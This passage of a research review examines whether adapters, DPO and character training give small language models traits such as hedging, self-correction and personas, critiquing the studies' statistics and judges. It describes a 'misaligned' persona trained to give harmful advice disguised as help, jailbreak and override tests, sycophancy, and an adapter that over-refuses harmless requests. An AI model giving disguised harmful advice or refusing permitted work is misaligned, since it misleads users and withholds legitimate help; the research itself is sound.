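Sadasivan attributes the false gain to the trained model writing long blocks of reasoning before its code, but that is hard to reconcile with the scores. When the limit was raised, the original model solved 35 more problems and the trained one solved three fewer, so the 512-token limit must mostly have cut off the original's answers. Perhaps the original model reasoned at length before coding, and training had shortened its answers. Hugging Face's *Qwen3-0.6B-Code* page, where a developer shares a version of the same model fine-tuned for programming, lists 38.4% for the original. That is much closer to the rescored 36.0% than to the 14.6% it scored under the 512-token limit.

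The draft also reported a 33.9-point rise on a self-awareness score, based on Claude Opus 4.6's grading of answers to 500 test cases. The judge's prompts had been inconsistent, and it scored hedging phrases from the training data as good calibration whether or not they fitted the answer. (LLM judges more often mark hedging down, so inconsistent prompts can evidently outweigh their usual bias.) With identical prompts and settings, the trained model scored 12.07 out of 25 and the original 12.39. The difference of −0.32 is negligible, at about 1% of the scale. The 33.9 points must come from a different scale, since this one ends at 25.

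Sadasivan also told each model that its first answer was wrong and checked whether it recovered. The original model recovered in 10.5% of cases and the trained one in 7.5%, although training had taught it to write phrases like "let me reconsider". Sadasivan calls this "self-correction theater" but does not report how many conversations were tested. If there were 200, the gap would be six conversations, or about one standard error, so it is safer to conclude that training failed to improve recovery than that it made recovery worse.

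### A larger student and a second subject

Sadasivan next tried Qwen3-1.7B, expecting a larger model to lose less of its ability, and then Gemma 4 E2B on French cuisine.

| Student | Training | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Attention-only adapter | Coding | 83.5% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Adapter on all matrices, rank 32 | Coding | 83.5% | 62.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Reasoning blocks masked | Coding | 83.5% | 51.2% |
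| Gemma 4 E2B | Attention-only adapter, rank 64, then DPO | Cooking checklist | 0.452 | 0.379 |

The training data explain much of the damage to coding. Sadasivan found that 89% of the teachers' answers were English essays with markdown formatting, not code. When asked for a program, the trained Qwen3-1.7B wrote an essay about one. A round of DPO on pairs filtered for format gave the same pattern. The coding experiments therefore can't separate the effect of the traits from the effect of training on essays and testing on code. Fine-tuning doesn't have to hurt a model this small. Hugging Face reports that full fine-tuning on programming answers raised Qwen3-0.6B's score from 38.4% to 46.3%. A fairer test would train on working programs with the same hedges and self-checks around them.

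The cooking experiment avoids this problem. French cuisine has codified answers on topics such as mother sauces and knife cuts, and an essay is a reasonable way to give them. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote a checklist of three to five facts that a good answer needs for each of 100 held-out prompts. Coverage is the share of those facts that the model's answer contains. It fell by 7.3 points, yet Sadasivan inspected the training answers and found the correct facts in all of them. The one on beurre blanc, a butter sauce, even included the critical temperature of 88°C.

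Because the training data were correct, the model did not get worse by learning mistakes from its teachers, which would have been the simplest explanation. Correct data would not necessarily have helped it on held-out prompts, since knowing about beurre blanc does little for a question on knife cuts, but that would explain only a lack of improvement, not a decline.

### Why a uniform style is cheap to learn

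Sadasivan attributes this to the SFT loss, which favours whatever recurs across the training answers. Those answers were uniform in style but varied in content, so training could reduce the loss much more easily by fitting the style.

A toy calculation, with invented probabilities, gives a sense of the difference. Suppose all 1,085 answers begin with the same six-token opener, and that training raises the probability of each of those tokens from 0.1 to 0.99. The loss on a token falls from 2.30 to 0.01:

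$$1{,}085 \times 6 \times (2.30 - 0.01) \approx 14{,}900$$

Now take a fact that occurs once, such as the 88°C, and suppose that it occupies two tokens whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99:

$$2 \times (4.61 - 0.01) \approx 9.2$$

Learning the opener reduces the loss about 1,600 times as much as learning the temperature does. If each answer held five such facts, they would account for about 49,900 of the loss, more than the opener does. But the model would have to learn each of the 5,425 facts separately, from a single example, while every example in the dataset trains the model towards the same opener.

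This explains why style comes first, but not why a model should lose facts it already had. Once the opener's tokens reach a probability of 0.99, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and nothing in the loss rewards forgetting. Sadasivan proposes that training redirected the attention matrices towards style, so that the model could no longer reach knowledge stored in its MLPs. No experiment in the study tests this, and Sadasivan concedes that the evidence doesn't isolate the mechanism. A simpler possibility is that openers, headers and teaching asides take up room, so the answer mentions fewer items on the checklist. Asking the model directly for each missing fact would help to distinguish between these explanations.

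Other work supports the claim that uniform text is easy to learn. *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) describes shuffling answers between prompts, so that each question is paired with another question's answer. The boilerplate stays just as predictable, because a model can produce it without using the question, but the reasoning tokens become harder to predict.

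Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, measured the imbalance in a different kind of training. Their student writes its own solution to a maths problem. A copy of the model that has seen the reference solution then acts as teacher, and training reduces the divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities. In Qwen3-1.7B the average divergence was 0.68 on style words such as "maybe" and "wait", against 0.12 on mathematical words. In Qwen3-8B it was 0.56 against 0.05. The imbalance therefore appeared in the larger model too, though the averages cover only ten problems. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) describes a related effect, in which commas and words like "the" dominate the training signal. It appears when the student has to match the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary, which ordinary SFT doesn't require.

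However, style words do not always have a low loss. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) examines models fine-tuned on long written-out reasoning and finds the highest remaining loss on words that mark a turn in the argument, while routine arithmetic such as "3 + 2 = 5" has a low loss. A token has a low loss when the model can predict it easily, whether it belongs to the style or to the content.

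The developer with a thousand cautious answers can easily train a model to start every answer with "I'm not certain, but". Teaching it to hedge only when it is likely to be wrong is about as hard as teaching it a fact, because whether to hedge then depends on the question.

### Testing the conclusion

Sadasivan concludes that at this scale SFT and DPO adapters transfer style without the underlying ability, and that this failure holds across three model families and two subjects. But the table of adapter results covers only Qwen3 and Gemma 4. Qwen3.5, the claimed third family, appears only in a separate experiment on attention heads.

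The missing trait measurements are a more serious problem. Sadasivan reports rescored trait results after training only for Qwen3-0.6B. For Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E2B, the table gives only the drop in task performance. The finding that training did not change the trait is therefore based only on the smallest model, and the larger two may or may not have become better at hedging or checking.

Sampling error matters too, with only 164 problems. For two pass rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ on $n$ problems each, the standard error of the difference is roughly

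$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

For Qwen3-0.6B, with rates of 0.36 and 0.28, the standard error is 5.1 points, so the 8-point fall is about 1.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in eight. If Sadasivan used the same 164 problems, the standard error for Qwen3-1.7B is 4.7 points and the 15.8-point fall is about 3.4 standard errors. That is likely, because 83.5%, 67.7%, 62.8% and 51.2% all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 164. The formula also treats the two sets of answers as independent. Because they are answers to the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would probably be more precise.

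The withdrawn gain of 15.3 points was also about 3.4 standard errors. It would have passed a significance test, which takes the scores as given and can't show that a token limit distorted one of them.

The study gives no spread for the cooking result. If coverage has a standard deviation of 0.3 between prompts, which seems plausible for checklists this short, the fall of 0.073 is about 1.7 standard errors. The falls are all in the same direction, and the one on Qwen3-1.7B is too large to be chance, but it comes from the experiment with the essays.

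The study also had no matched control, so it is unclear whether training on 1,085 GLM-5 answers without the added dispositions would have done the same harm. The largest student, Gemma 4 E2B, has only 2.3 billion effective parameters, a count that excludes its large embedding tables. Sadasivan makes no claim about larger models, and several studies of models with 4 to 32 billion parameters report better results.

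### Confidence that does not depend on being right

Sadasivan measured how the original Gemma 4 E2B behaved on 100 cooking prompts before trying to change its behaviour without further training. An answer counted as correct if it covered at least half the items on its checklist, and DeepSeek V3.2 labelled each answer as assertive or hedged.

| | Assertive | Hedged | Share assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
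| Correct | 53 | 5 | 91.4% |
| Wrong | 38 | 4 | 90.5% |

The model's tone was essentially unrelated to whether its answer was right. With so few answers, the difference in hedging between wrong and right answers has a margin of error of about 11 points either way. That is just narrow enough to rule out a gap like the one Sadi and colleagues found in five other models, which hedged 13.6 points more often when they were wrong.

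However, the checklist counts missing facts, so an answer that covers one fact out of four counts as wrong even if everything in it is true. An assertive tone would not be a fault in such an answer. Sadasivan reads the result as a sign of miscalibration from preference training, but did not compare the model with a version from before that training.

Similar results from other small models make the basic finding more credible. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Jon-Paul Cacioli screened seven models that state their confidence as a percentage. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) summarises the outcome as models of this size reporting near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are correct.

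Adding an "I don't know" option does not help much either. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, gave four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters multiple-choice questions, first without this option and then with it. The models rarely chose it. On one set of 100 questions, Qwen3-4B changed 23 of its wrong answers, only two to "I don't know" and 21 to a different option.

Switching can help identify wrong answers. When Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal treated every changed answer as an abstention, the share of questions answered wrongly fell from 40% to 20%, though this also discarded some correct answers. They also trained adapters on the multiple-choice task for two of the models. After training, the spread of the model's token probabilities, a common measure of uncertainty, was no longer very informative, but switching still was. An adapter can therefore make a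 model's probabilities more confident without making its answers more stable.

### Attention heads, probes and the five-step check

After the adapters failed, Sadasivan tried two methods that leave the weights unchanged. The first weakened the attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) whose activity differed most between right and wrong answers. Across five attempts on Gemma 4 E2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, none shifted a trait cleanly while preserving content, and the single apparent success disappeared with another random seed. The second used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the model's internal state at the last token whether an answer was correct, so that the system could add a hedge if it was not. Within the 100 prompts used for training, the probe separated right from wrong answers with a score of 0.683, where 0.5 is chance. On 193 fresh prompts, it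 scored 0.516. With a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, the probe scored no better than 0.519, but that model answered only nine of the fresh prompts correctly, so there were few correct answers to detect.

Sadasivan turned this experience into a check with five steps:

1. Cross-validate on the original prompts, and do not count a pass as evidence.
2. Test on fresh prompts from an independent generator.
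3. Test every trait the method targets, including those that seem less promising.
4. Repeat with internal states averaged over several layers.
5. Repeat on a model from another family.

The second and fifth steps apply to any trait study, but the fourth is specific to probes. Sadasivan suggests that a properly held-out test set would also have caught the two false gains. This seems doubtful, because a 512-token limit cuts off answers to new prompts as well as old ones. For adapters, the list needs at least a count of truncated answers and a judge that receives the same prompt for both models.

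### Other small-model trials

The closest counterexample comes from Cacioli, who trained rank-16 adapters on Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that tracks correctness. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli preregistered a plan to train only on questions where the model's most frequent answer was correct. This plan failed, with the score for separating right answers from wrong ones falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and the model giving near-maximum confidence 98.4% of the time.

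The filter had removed nearly all the low targets, so almost every training answer ended in "95%" and the model learned to write "95%". This is a small example of the uniform-style argument, and here a comparison supports it. When Cacioli put the removed questions back, the score rose to 0.774, while a control with the same targets shuffled between questions stayed at 0.501. An adapter on a 4-billion-parameter model can evidently learn to express doubt depending on the question, if the training data contain doubt and attach it to the right questions. Sadasivan's pipeline took its statements of doubt from the teachers and did not tie them to what the student knew.

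The improved version gave almost only two confidence values, 5% and 95%, and its answers were correct 22.3% and 77.1% of the time, respectively. It was not in the registered plan, and the result comes from one model and one random seed. Accuracy on new trivia questions also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%. The failed version lost almost exactly as much accuracy, though its training set contained only correct answers, so neither the low confidence targets nor the wrong answers in the second dataset can be the main cause. Something common to both runs, such as the short answer format or the training settings, is a more likely cause.

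On MMLU the same adapter appeared to raise accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%, but trivia training is unlikely to have taught the model that much about exam subjects. The answer format had changed, and Cacioli could extract an answer from only 66 of the shuffled control's 498 responses, so this comparison is weak evidence.

Cacioli's probes also worked where Sadasivan's did not. On separate test questions, a linear probe on Gemma 3 4B's last layer scored 0.805, and one on a middle layer scored 0.837. Cacioli's model is larger, its answers are a few words long, and the probe had 2,000 training examples, compared with 100 for Sadasivan's. Any of these could explain the difference. Sadasivan's result therefore doesn't show that small models in general lack an internal signal of whether their answers are correct that a probe can read.

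Self-correction seems easier to train when the training data contain real corrections. *ReflectEvo* (2025) reports that small models reflect poorly on their own answers without special training, but that training them on reflections they generated themselves significantly improved their question answering. However, the reflections that Mistral produced on a set of maths problems were too poor to use.

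*Project Aletheia* (2026) trained adapters on logic puzzle solutions that contain a mistake, its detection and its repair, all confirmed by a verifier. After one pass through the data, models that had only worked forwards began to backtrack. Whether the models solve more puzzles is a better test than visible backtracking alone, since Sadasivan's model also wrote "let me reconsider".

*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) applies that test to very small transformers on tasks with explicit rules, including Sudoku. Learning to verify steps improved the solutions even with verification switched off. Switching it on helped further if the model seldom rejected correct steps, though not in the smallest models, which had about a million parameters. The models were trained for the task, so we can infer little from the results about adding a habit to a general assistant.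 But the results fit Sadasivan's suggestion to try next training self-checking on problems where a program can confirm the outcome.

The source of the student's training answers may matter as much as the student's size. Alongside their own method, Zhao, Xie and colleagues ran ordinary SFT with rank-64 adapters on the same maths problems. The scores are averages over three competitions.

| Model | Original | SFT | Training on the student's own answers |
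|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 63.4 |

SFT lowered the average at every size. Zhao, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the concise reference solutions, which led the models to reason more briefly. The essays had a similar effect on Qwen3-1.7B, but here it occurred with correct solutions, no target trait and a model of 8 billion parameters. Some of the harm in Sadasivan's study may therefore come from imitating someone else's way of answering, regardless of the traits in the answers.

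In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) did change a trait at about the model size of Sadasivan's largest student. They reduced sycophancy in Gemma 2 2B and 9B by fine-tuning only the 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted it, and matched or beat the best existing methods on four benchmarks. Sadasivan's attention-only adapters were based on the hypothesis that dispositions are in attention and knowledge is in the MLPs. If sycophancy is typical of dispositions, those adapters may have been training the wrong matrices.

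## Character and personality training repeated in several model families

Two studies report that a single recipe gives a chosen character or trait to Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Their student models have 4 to 32 billion parameters, all larger than Sadasivan's. AI companies already shape their assistants' personalities this way and call it character training, but they publish few details. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* (2026) describes the practice as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026. Maiya and colleagues published the first open implementation in November 2025.

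### The open recipe, stage by stage

The 11 personas include sarcastic, poetic and mathematical ones. Three others concern values more directly. The "loving" persona is gentle and validates feelings, "flourishing" is candid and puts humanity's good first, and "misaligned" gives harmful advice disguised as help. Maiya and colleagues wrote each constitution by hand and revised it after testing early models.

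The first stage is DPO on pairs of answers, each with one in-character answer from GLM 4.5 Air and one ordinary answer from the student. Some prompts come from LIMA and the rest from a new list designed to bring out each statement in the constitution. To keep GLM in character, Maiya and colleagues write the first sentence of its private reasoning, which is about wanting the answer to fit its traits. They later discard the reasoning. Each persona's dataset has about 6 million tokens.

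In the second stage, the student generates its own training text, with the constitution included in its instructions. It answers ten prompts about itself, such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, 1,000 times each, and holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. Maiya and colleagues then train a second rank-64 adapter with one pass of SFT over these 12,000 transcripts (about 8 million tokens) and merge it with the first.

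This second stage may help because the reflections contain details of the character that the constitution leaves out, and because the student does not have to imitate another model's way of answering. Such imitation may have caused some of the harm in the small-model studies.

### Three models, one character

To measure revealed preferences, Maiya and colleagues told each model to answer an ordinary user message while adopting one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which. GLM then judged which trait the model had picked. With 25,000 answers and about 150 traits, each trait appeared in roughly 330 comparisons. The results were used to give each trait an Elo rating, the system used in chess, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

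Before training, Qwen tended to choose methodical and formal traits, Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable, enthusiastic and anxious. The average rank correlation between the three models rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the loving constitution, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

GLM wrote the chosen answers for all three students and also judged their choices, so some of this convergence may be towards GLM's manner rather than a loving character. GLM's manner can't explain all of it, because training on the misaligned constitution used the same teacher and judge but roughly reversed the changes, making Llama more argumentative and less remorseful. Comparing models trained on different personas would help to separate the two influences. If Llama trained to be loving and Qwen trained to be sarcastic also ranked traits more alike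 than before training, the shared teacher would be the likely reason.

### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues tested whether personas persist when a prompt tells the model to break character. They trained a small classifier to recognise which of the 11 personas an answer expressed, then added such instructions to 500 prompts. On average, the trained personas remained more recognisable than those produced by prompting or activation steering.

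The eight instructions differ, however. One is to ignore role-play and answer in line with the model's real identity, while another is "Please respond in a neutral, natural tone and style". A model that stays sarcastic after the second has not followed a reasonable request. A developer training a cautious model might not want this persistence, since users should be able to ask for an answer without hedges.

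In another test, the original model answers the first message in its usual style, and the trained model answers the user's follow-up, "Tell me more". The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which combines how many of a persona's answers it identifies with how often it is right when it names that persona. Guessing among 11 personas would score about 0.09. The lower rows show how often GLM judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than each alternative's.

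| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognition, DPO alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Persona recognition, both stages | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Coherence wins against prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Coherence wins against steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Coherence wins against DPO alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The second stage improved recognition in all three families, but it more than doubled the amount of training. Maiya and colleagues did not compare it with training on 8 million more tokens of ordinary in-character answers, so the gain may not depend on introspection. They say the mechanism needs further study, for instance by varying the amount and source of the introspective data.

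*Post draft (rewrite, 2026-09-08)* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It comes from an unpublished project with 134 trait adapters on Qwen3.5-4B, whose notes the AI model Claude compiled, so it deserves less weight than a finished paper. The introspection stage mainly added one direction common to all the adapters, which turned advice to the user into first-person speech in character. It added little about the particular trait, although the complete personas did shift behaviour further than DPO alone. A persona classifier could easily recognise first-person speech in character.

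The coherence results also depend on GLM as the judge. The trained students had learned from GLM's text and the prompted ones had not, so the trained students would have an advantage if GLM's judgements are biased towards its own style. This bias would affect the comparison with DPO alone less, because both versions had learned from GLM. For Gemma, the 56.5% against prompting has a standard error of 6.2 points, so it is compatible with no advantage. Maiya and colleagues found that Gemma already played its personas with restraint when prompted.

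Steering was harder to transfer between the three model families than character training, which used the same data pipeline for all of them. Maiya and colleagues found the steering strength for each family by trial and error, and the values that produced similar answers were 0.7 for Llama, 4.0 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

### Benchmark scores after character training

Maiya and colleagues conclude that character training does not degrade capability, except with the misaligned persona. They tested three of the 11 personas on five multiple-choice benchmarks, scored by log-likelihood. The table shows results for three of these benchmarks: TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions), Winogrande (identifying what an ambiguous word refers to) and MMLU.

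| Model | Test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 45.9 | 42.9 | 45.4 | 34.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Winogrande | 72.6 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 67.4 | 64.1 | 65.3 | 53.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 54.7 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 35.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Winogrande | 59.5 | 70.2 | 70.0 | 67.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.1 | 74.2 | 74.4 | 73.5 |
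| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 43.9 | 44.5 | 46.6 | 35.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Winogrande | 61.2 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 60.6 | 59.5 | 59.2 | 56.8 |

The conclusion is too favourable for Qwen. Its TruthfulQA score fell by 7.3 points under the loving persona and by 6.8 points, about four standard errors, under the flourishing persona, even though that persona is supposed to tell hard truths. Its Winogrande score rose by more than ten points under both personas.

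A gentle manner is unlikely to have taught Qwen to resolve ambiguous words, and training on the misaligned persona produced most of the same gain. The more likely cause is something common to all the runs, such as the prompts, GLM's text or a change in how Qwen handles the test format. The same probably applies to Qwen's fall on TruthfulQA, because two quite different benign personas lowered the score almost equally. Gemma shows a similar pattern on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation, where all three personas raised its score by 3.7 to 6.0 points. Maiya and colleagues did not include a control adapter trained in the same way without a persona, which would have shown whether the personas caused these changes.

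The misaligned persona's lower scores are partly intended, since its constitution calls for plausible but misleading advice. But the drop on MMLU was much larger for Llama (13.5 points) than for Qwen (0.6 points). The same training recipe can therefore produce a similar character in two models but have very different side effects.

The misaligned persona is also an exception to the claim that character training changes manner rather than content. When a user who was fed up with their husband asked what to do, the misaligned Llama encouraged doubts about whether the marriage was worth continuing, so the training had changed the advice as well as its tone. Whether content changes seems to depend on the behaviour the constitution describes. The sarcastic, casual and poetic models still refused to say where to buy steroids because nothing in their constitutions gave them a reason to stop refusing.

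### Single traits that add and subtract

In *Persona Cartography*, Baines, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2026) adapted the recipe from whole characters to single traits. For each Big Five trait, they trained one adapter to raise it and one to lower it. The student models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and 32B, and Gemma 3 4B, 12B and 27B. Each constitution describes an assistant that is high or low in one trait and does not vary in the others.

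They also found that the adapters were more specific when the teacher wrote both answers in each preference pair, so that its style did not distinguish the chosen one. Along the main directions in which these adapters' weights differed, adapters that raise a trait lay on the opposite side of the original model from adapters that lower it. This pattern did not appear when the rejected answers came from the student, perhaps because a shared shift towards the teacher's style obscured it.

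On Llama, all ten adapters moved their own trait more than any other. Baines and colleagues then treated the adapters as quantities that they could scale, reverse and add:

$$W' = W + \sum_i s_i\,\Delta W_i$$

Here $\Delta W_i$ is the correction from adapter $i$, and $s_i$ is its scale. A scale of 1 applies the adapter as trained, 0.5 applies half of it and −1 reverses it. *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim) had already merged and scaled personality traits using the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the pretrained model.

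Adding the weights is always possible, but nothing guarantees that the effects on behaviour add up too. For a small enough change, a trait score $b$ responds roughly in proportion:

$$b(W') \approx b(W) + \sum_i s_i\,\big\langle \nabla b(W),\,\Delta W_i\big\rangle$$

The term in brackets is the effect of adapter $i$ alone. If the approximation holds, doubling an adapter doubles its effect, reversing it reverses the effect, and when two adapters are combined, their effects add. For larger changes, products such as $s_1 s_2$ also matter, and the sum no longer predicts the result.

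Baines and colleagues found the approximation fairly good at moderate scales. When they combined an adapter for low conscientiousness with one for high extraversion, both traits were close to where each adapter alone had put them. The other three traits were harder to predict. With five adapters combined on Llama, MMLU accuracy held up reasonably well until the scales added up to about 2, and this limit was higher for larger models.

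*Personality in weight space*, from the project with 134 adapters, reports less encouraging results. When trait directions were mixed, the combined effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by about half of that sum. Traits that reinforced each other combined better than opposing ones. The less encouraging results may come from the model, the scales or the choice of traits. A developer who wants a model to be both cautious and warm should therefore test the adapters together rather than rely on separate tests.

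The traits also needed very little capacity. Baines and colleagues compressed finished rank-64 adapters and found that the traits remained strong even at rank 1. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, this reduces the correction from 524,288 numbers to 8,192. A rank-1 correction has the form $\Delta W x = b\,(a \cdot x)$, so it shifts the output along a fixed direction $b$ by an amount that depends on the input $x$, whereas activation steering usually adds the same amount every time. Each adapted matrix has its own $a$ and $b$, so the whole adapter does more than shift the output along a single direction. Baines and colleagues leave open whether training directly at such a low rank would work as well.

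### Frustration, refusals and long conversations

The strongest evidence of changed behaviour outside Llama comes from a test that Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) introduced in *Gemma Needs Help*. The user repeatedly tells the model that its answer is wrong, and a judge scores how frustrated the replies become. Gemma and Gemini models showed signs of distress that other families did not. The pretrained models were similar across families, so the difference seems to come from later training. When Soligo and colleagues gave models a neutral opening to continue, 6% of instruction-tuned Gemma's answers were highly frustrated, compared with 2% for pretrained Gemma and none for instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo. DPO on 280 pairs of answers cut the share of highly frustrated answers in their tests from 35% to 0.3%.

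Baines and colleagues ran an eight-turn version of the test with impossible puzzles on Gemma 3 27B. Their adapter for low neuroticism reduced frustration, and the one for high neuroticism increased it. Reversing either adapter had much the same effect as applying the other. Soligo and colleagues had trained specifically for calm in this kind of conversation, while the neuroticism adapters came from a general description of the trait, so the trait carried over to a situation its training did not target. Because the puzzles have no solution, the test can't show whether a calmer Gemma also reasons better.

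The problem may also be specific to one generation of the family. *failing to ragebait the new gemma* reports that Gemma 4 does not seem to get as frustrated under similar pressure.

On Llama, some traits affected safety in ways their everyday meaning would not suggest. Lowering agreeableness made the model comply with more harmful requests, perhaps because the constitution defined agreeableness to include altruism as well as compliance. Raising agreeableness made jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) less successful, but the model also refused more harmless requests. Adding the adapter for high conscientiousness preserved the protection against jailbreaks with few extra refusals.

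The adapter's effect on Llama's openness also lasted over 15 turns, whereas a system prompt lowered openness at first but the model then drifted back. This comparison used only 20 conversations for each setting.

### What the control adapter changed

Baines and colleagues included the control that the earlier study lacked. They trained an adapter in the same way, but with a constitution telling the model not to vary in any of the five traits. This adapter still affected Gemma's frustration, and it changed how often Llama apologised after a user wrongly contradicted it. The effect on Llama was almost as large as that of the adapter for high agreeableness.

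Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original model apologises wrongly in 20% of cases, the control in 45% and the agreeable model in 50%. Training for agreeableness seems to add 30 percentage points of sycophancy when the agreeable model is compared with the original, but only 5 when it is compared with the control. Researchers who report only the change from the original model, as Maiya and colleagues do, could be making an error of this size and be unable to detect it.

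The control may also be an imperfect baseline, because telling a model to hold all its traits steady may itself change its manner, perhaps making it unusually even or deferential. Baines and colleagues consider this likely but can't rule out something else in the training recipe. They also found one direction in the weights that separated the original model from all ten trait adapters. They tried to clean up the adapters by shifting them along that direction, but this also removed the traits.

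*Big Five factor adapters (Persona Cartography's own ten dials)*, an outside attempt to retrain the ten adapters, points to a similar common effect. It is part of the same unpublished project and used Qwen3.5-4B, the DPO stage alone and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge. All ten adapters moved their own trait in the intended direction, and eight moved it more than any other trait. But the eight adapters aimed at traits other than conscientiousness all lowered conscientiousness too, by about 20% of the available room on average. Likewise, the eight not aimed at intellect, the project's counterpart to openness, all lowered intellect, by about 17%. Because these adapters include pairs with opposite aims, the traits they target are unlikely to explain the shared drops. However, the original model scored high on both conscientiousness and intellect, which left more room to fall, and the scores rest on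 only 24 prompts and one training run for each adapter.

To look for traits without assuming the Big Five, Baines and colleagues added a 72-item questionnaire to the end of 2,500 conversations with Llama and analysed which answers went together. They found four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. They then trained one adapter to raise initiative and another to lower it. Raising it worked, lowering it worked less well, and both adapters reduced epistemic caution. Because the adapters had opposite aims, the loss of caution again looks like an effect of the training process, which matters to a developer who wants a cautious model.

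### A model that had never heard of AI

Baines and colleagues also tried the recipe on talkie, a model trained only on text from before 1930, but it failed. Talkie had no concept of an AI assistant and misinterpreted modern phrasing. The original talkie recommended "thinking calmly and seriously of death" when asked how to keep calm before the next day's deadline.

They rewrote the constitutions to change the character from an AI assistant to "a correspondent of the year 1928". They put the training prompts into the language of the period, instructed the teacher to leave out anything invented later, and instructed the judge not to mark old-fashioned prose as incoherent. They had to drop the multiple-choice tests because talkie answered with digits where the scoring required letters. Some adapters clearly worked and others did not. At twice its trained strength, the adapter for low conscientiousness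 reduced an answer about resisting a distracting habit to the four words "by not going back".

The failure with talkie shows how much Llama, Qwen and Gemma have in common. Their developers trained all three on recent text and then tuned them to act as assistants, so a constitution beginning "I am an AI assistant" refers to something already covered in their training. Success in these three families is evidence that the recipe works on modern assistant models, which is what most developers need, but it is weaker evidence for models trained differently. The experiment can't show which difference mattered most, because talkie is also less coherent than modern models.

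### What the repetitions have in common

The two main studies cover three families, and Baines and colleagues add several sizes within two of them. How much this repetition shows depends on what changed between the runs. Suppose the measured shift in family $i$ is

$$y_i = \tau + c + e_i$$

where $\tau$ is the real change in the trait, $c$ is whatever the shared teacher, recipe and judge contribute, and $e_i$ is peculiar to that family. Averaging over more families shrinks the last term but leaves $c$ untouched. If GLM as judge mistakes its own manner for warmth, it will do so in Llama, Qwen and Gemma alike, and the three results will agree for the wrong reason. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that their use of model-based judges may introduce bias and circularity, and they call for human raters and additional judges.

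When Baines and colleagues replaced the teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, with DeepSeek V3.2, the adapters behaved essentially the same, so the traits do not seem to depend on one teacher's text. But for that second teacher, and for the five students other than Llama 3.1 8B, they ran only MMLU and a multiple-choice Big Five questionnaire, apart from the frustration test on Gemma 3 27B. For most of the six models, questionnaire answers are therefore the only evidence that the adapters work.

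The retraining on Qwen3.5-4B changed the judge but kept GLM as the teacher. The two checks make it less likely that a quirk of GLM explains all the results. Neither check changed both the teacher and the judge, and the second comes from unpublished notes.

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) applies a different recipe to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, and uses a different kind of measurement, namely which beliefs the model favours in its choices. The models were trained on one level of an inventory of beliefs, and the tests also covered its other levels. Adapters trained from different random seeds changed each model's activations in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to 0.98, where 1 means identical. Adding a direction estimated from the trained level to the untrained model was often enough to shift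 its choices at the other levels. The largest shifts were 30% to 60% as big as those from training.

The same study also tested for specificity. Removing the part of an adapter specific to its belief lowered how often Llama chose that belief over equally positive or negative ones from 51.1% to 44.8%. Removing the part specific to another of these beliefs lowered it only to 49.9%. Qwen gave similar results and Gemma less clear ones. Since both removals start from the same adapter, general effects of training can't easily explain the difference.

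Newer studies tend to increase the number of model families before the number of teacher models. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained rank-16 adapters on five models, including gpt-oss-120b and recent Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma models, to give each model five different conceptions of itself. Each adapter comes from a single random seed. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the training answers, so agreement between the five models could reflect Claude's way of writing about identity.

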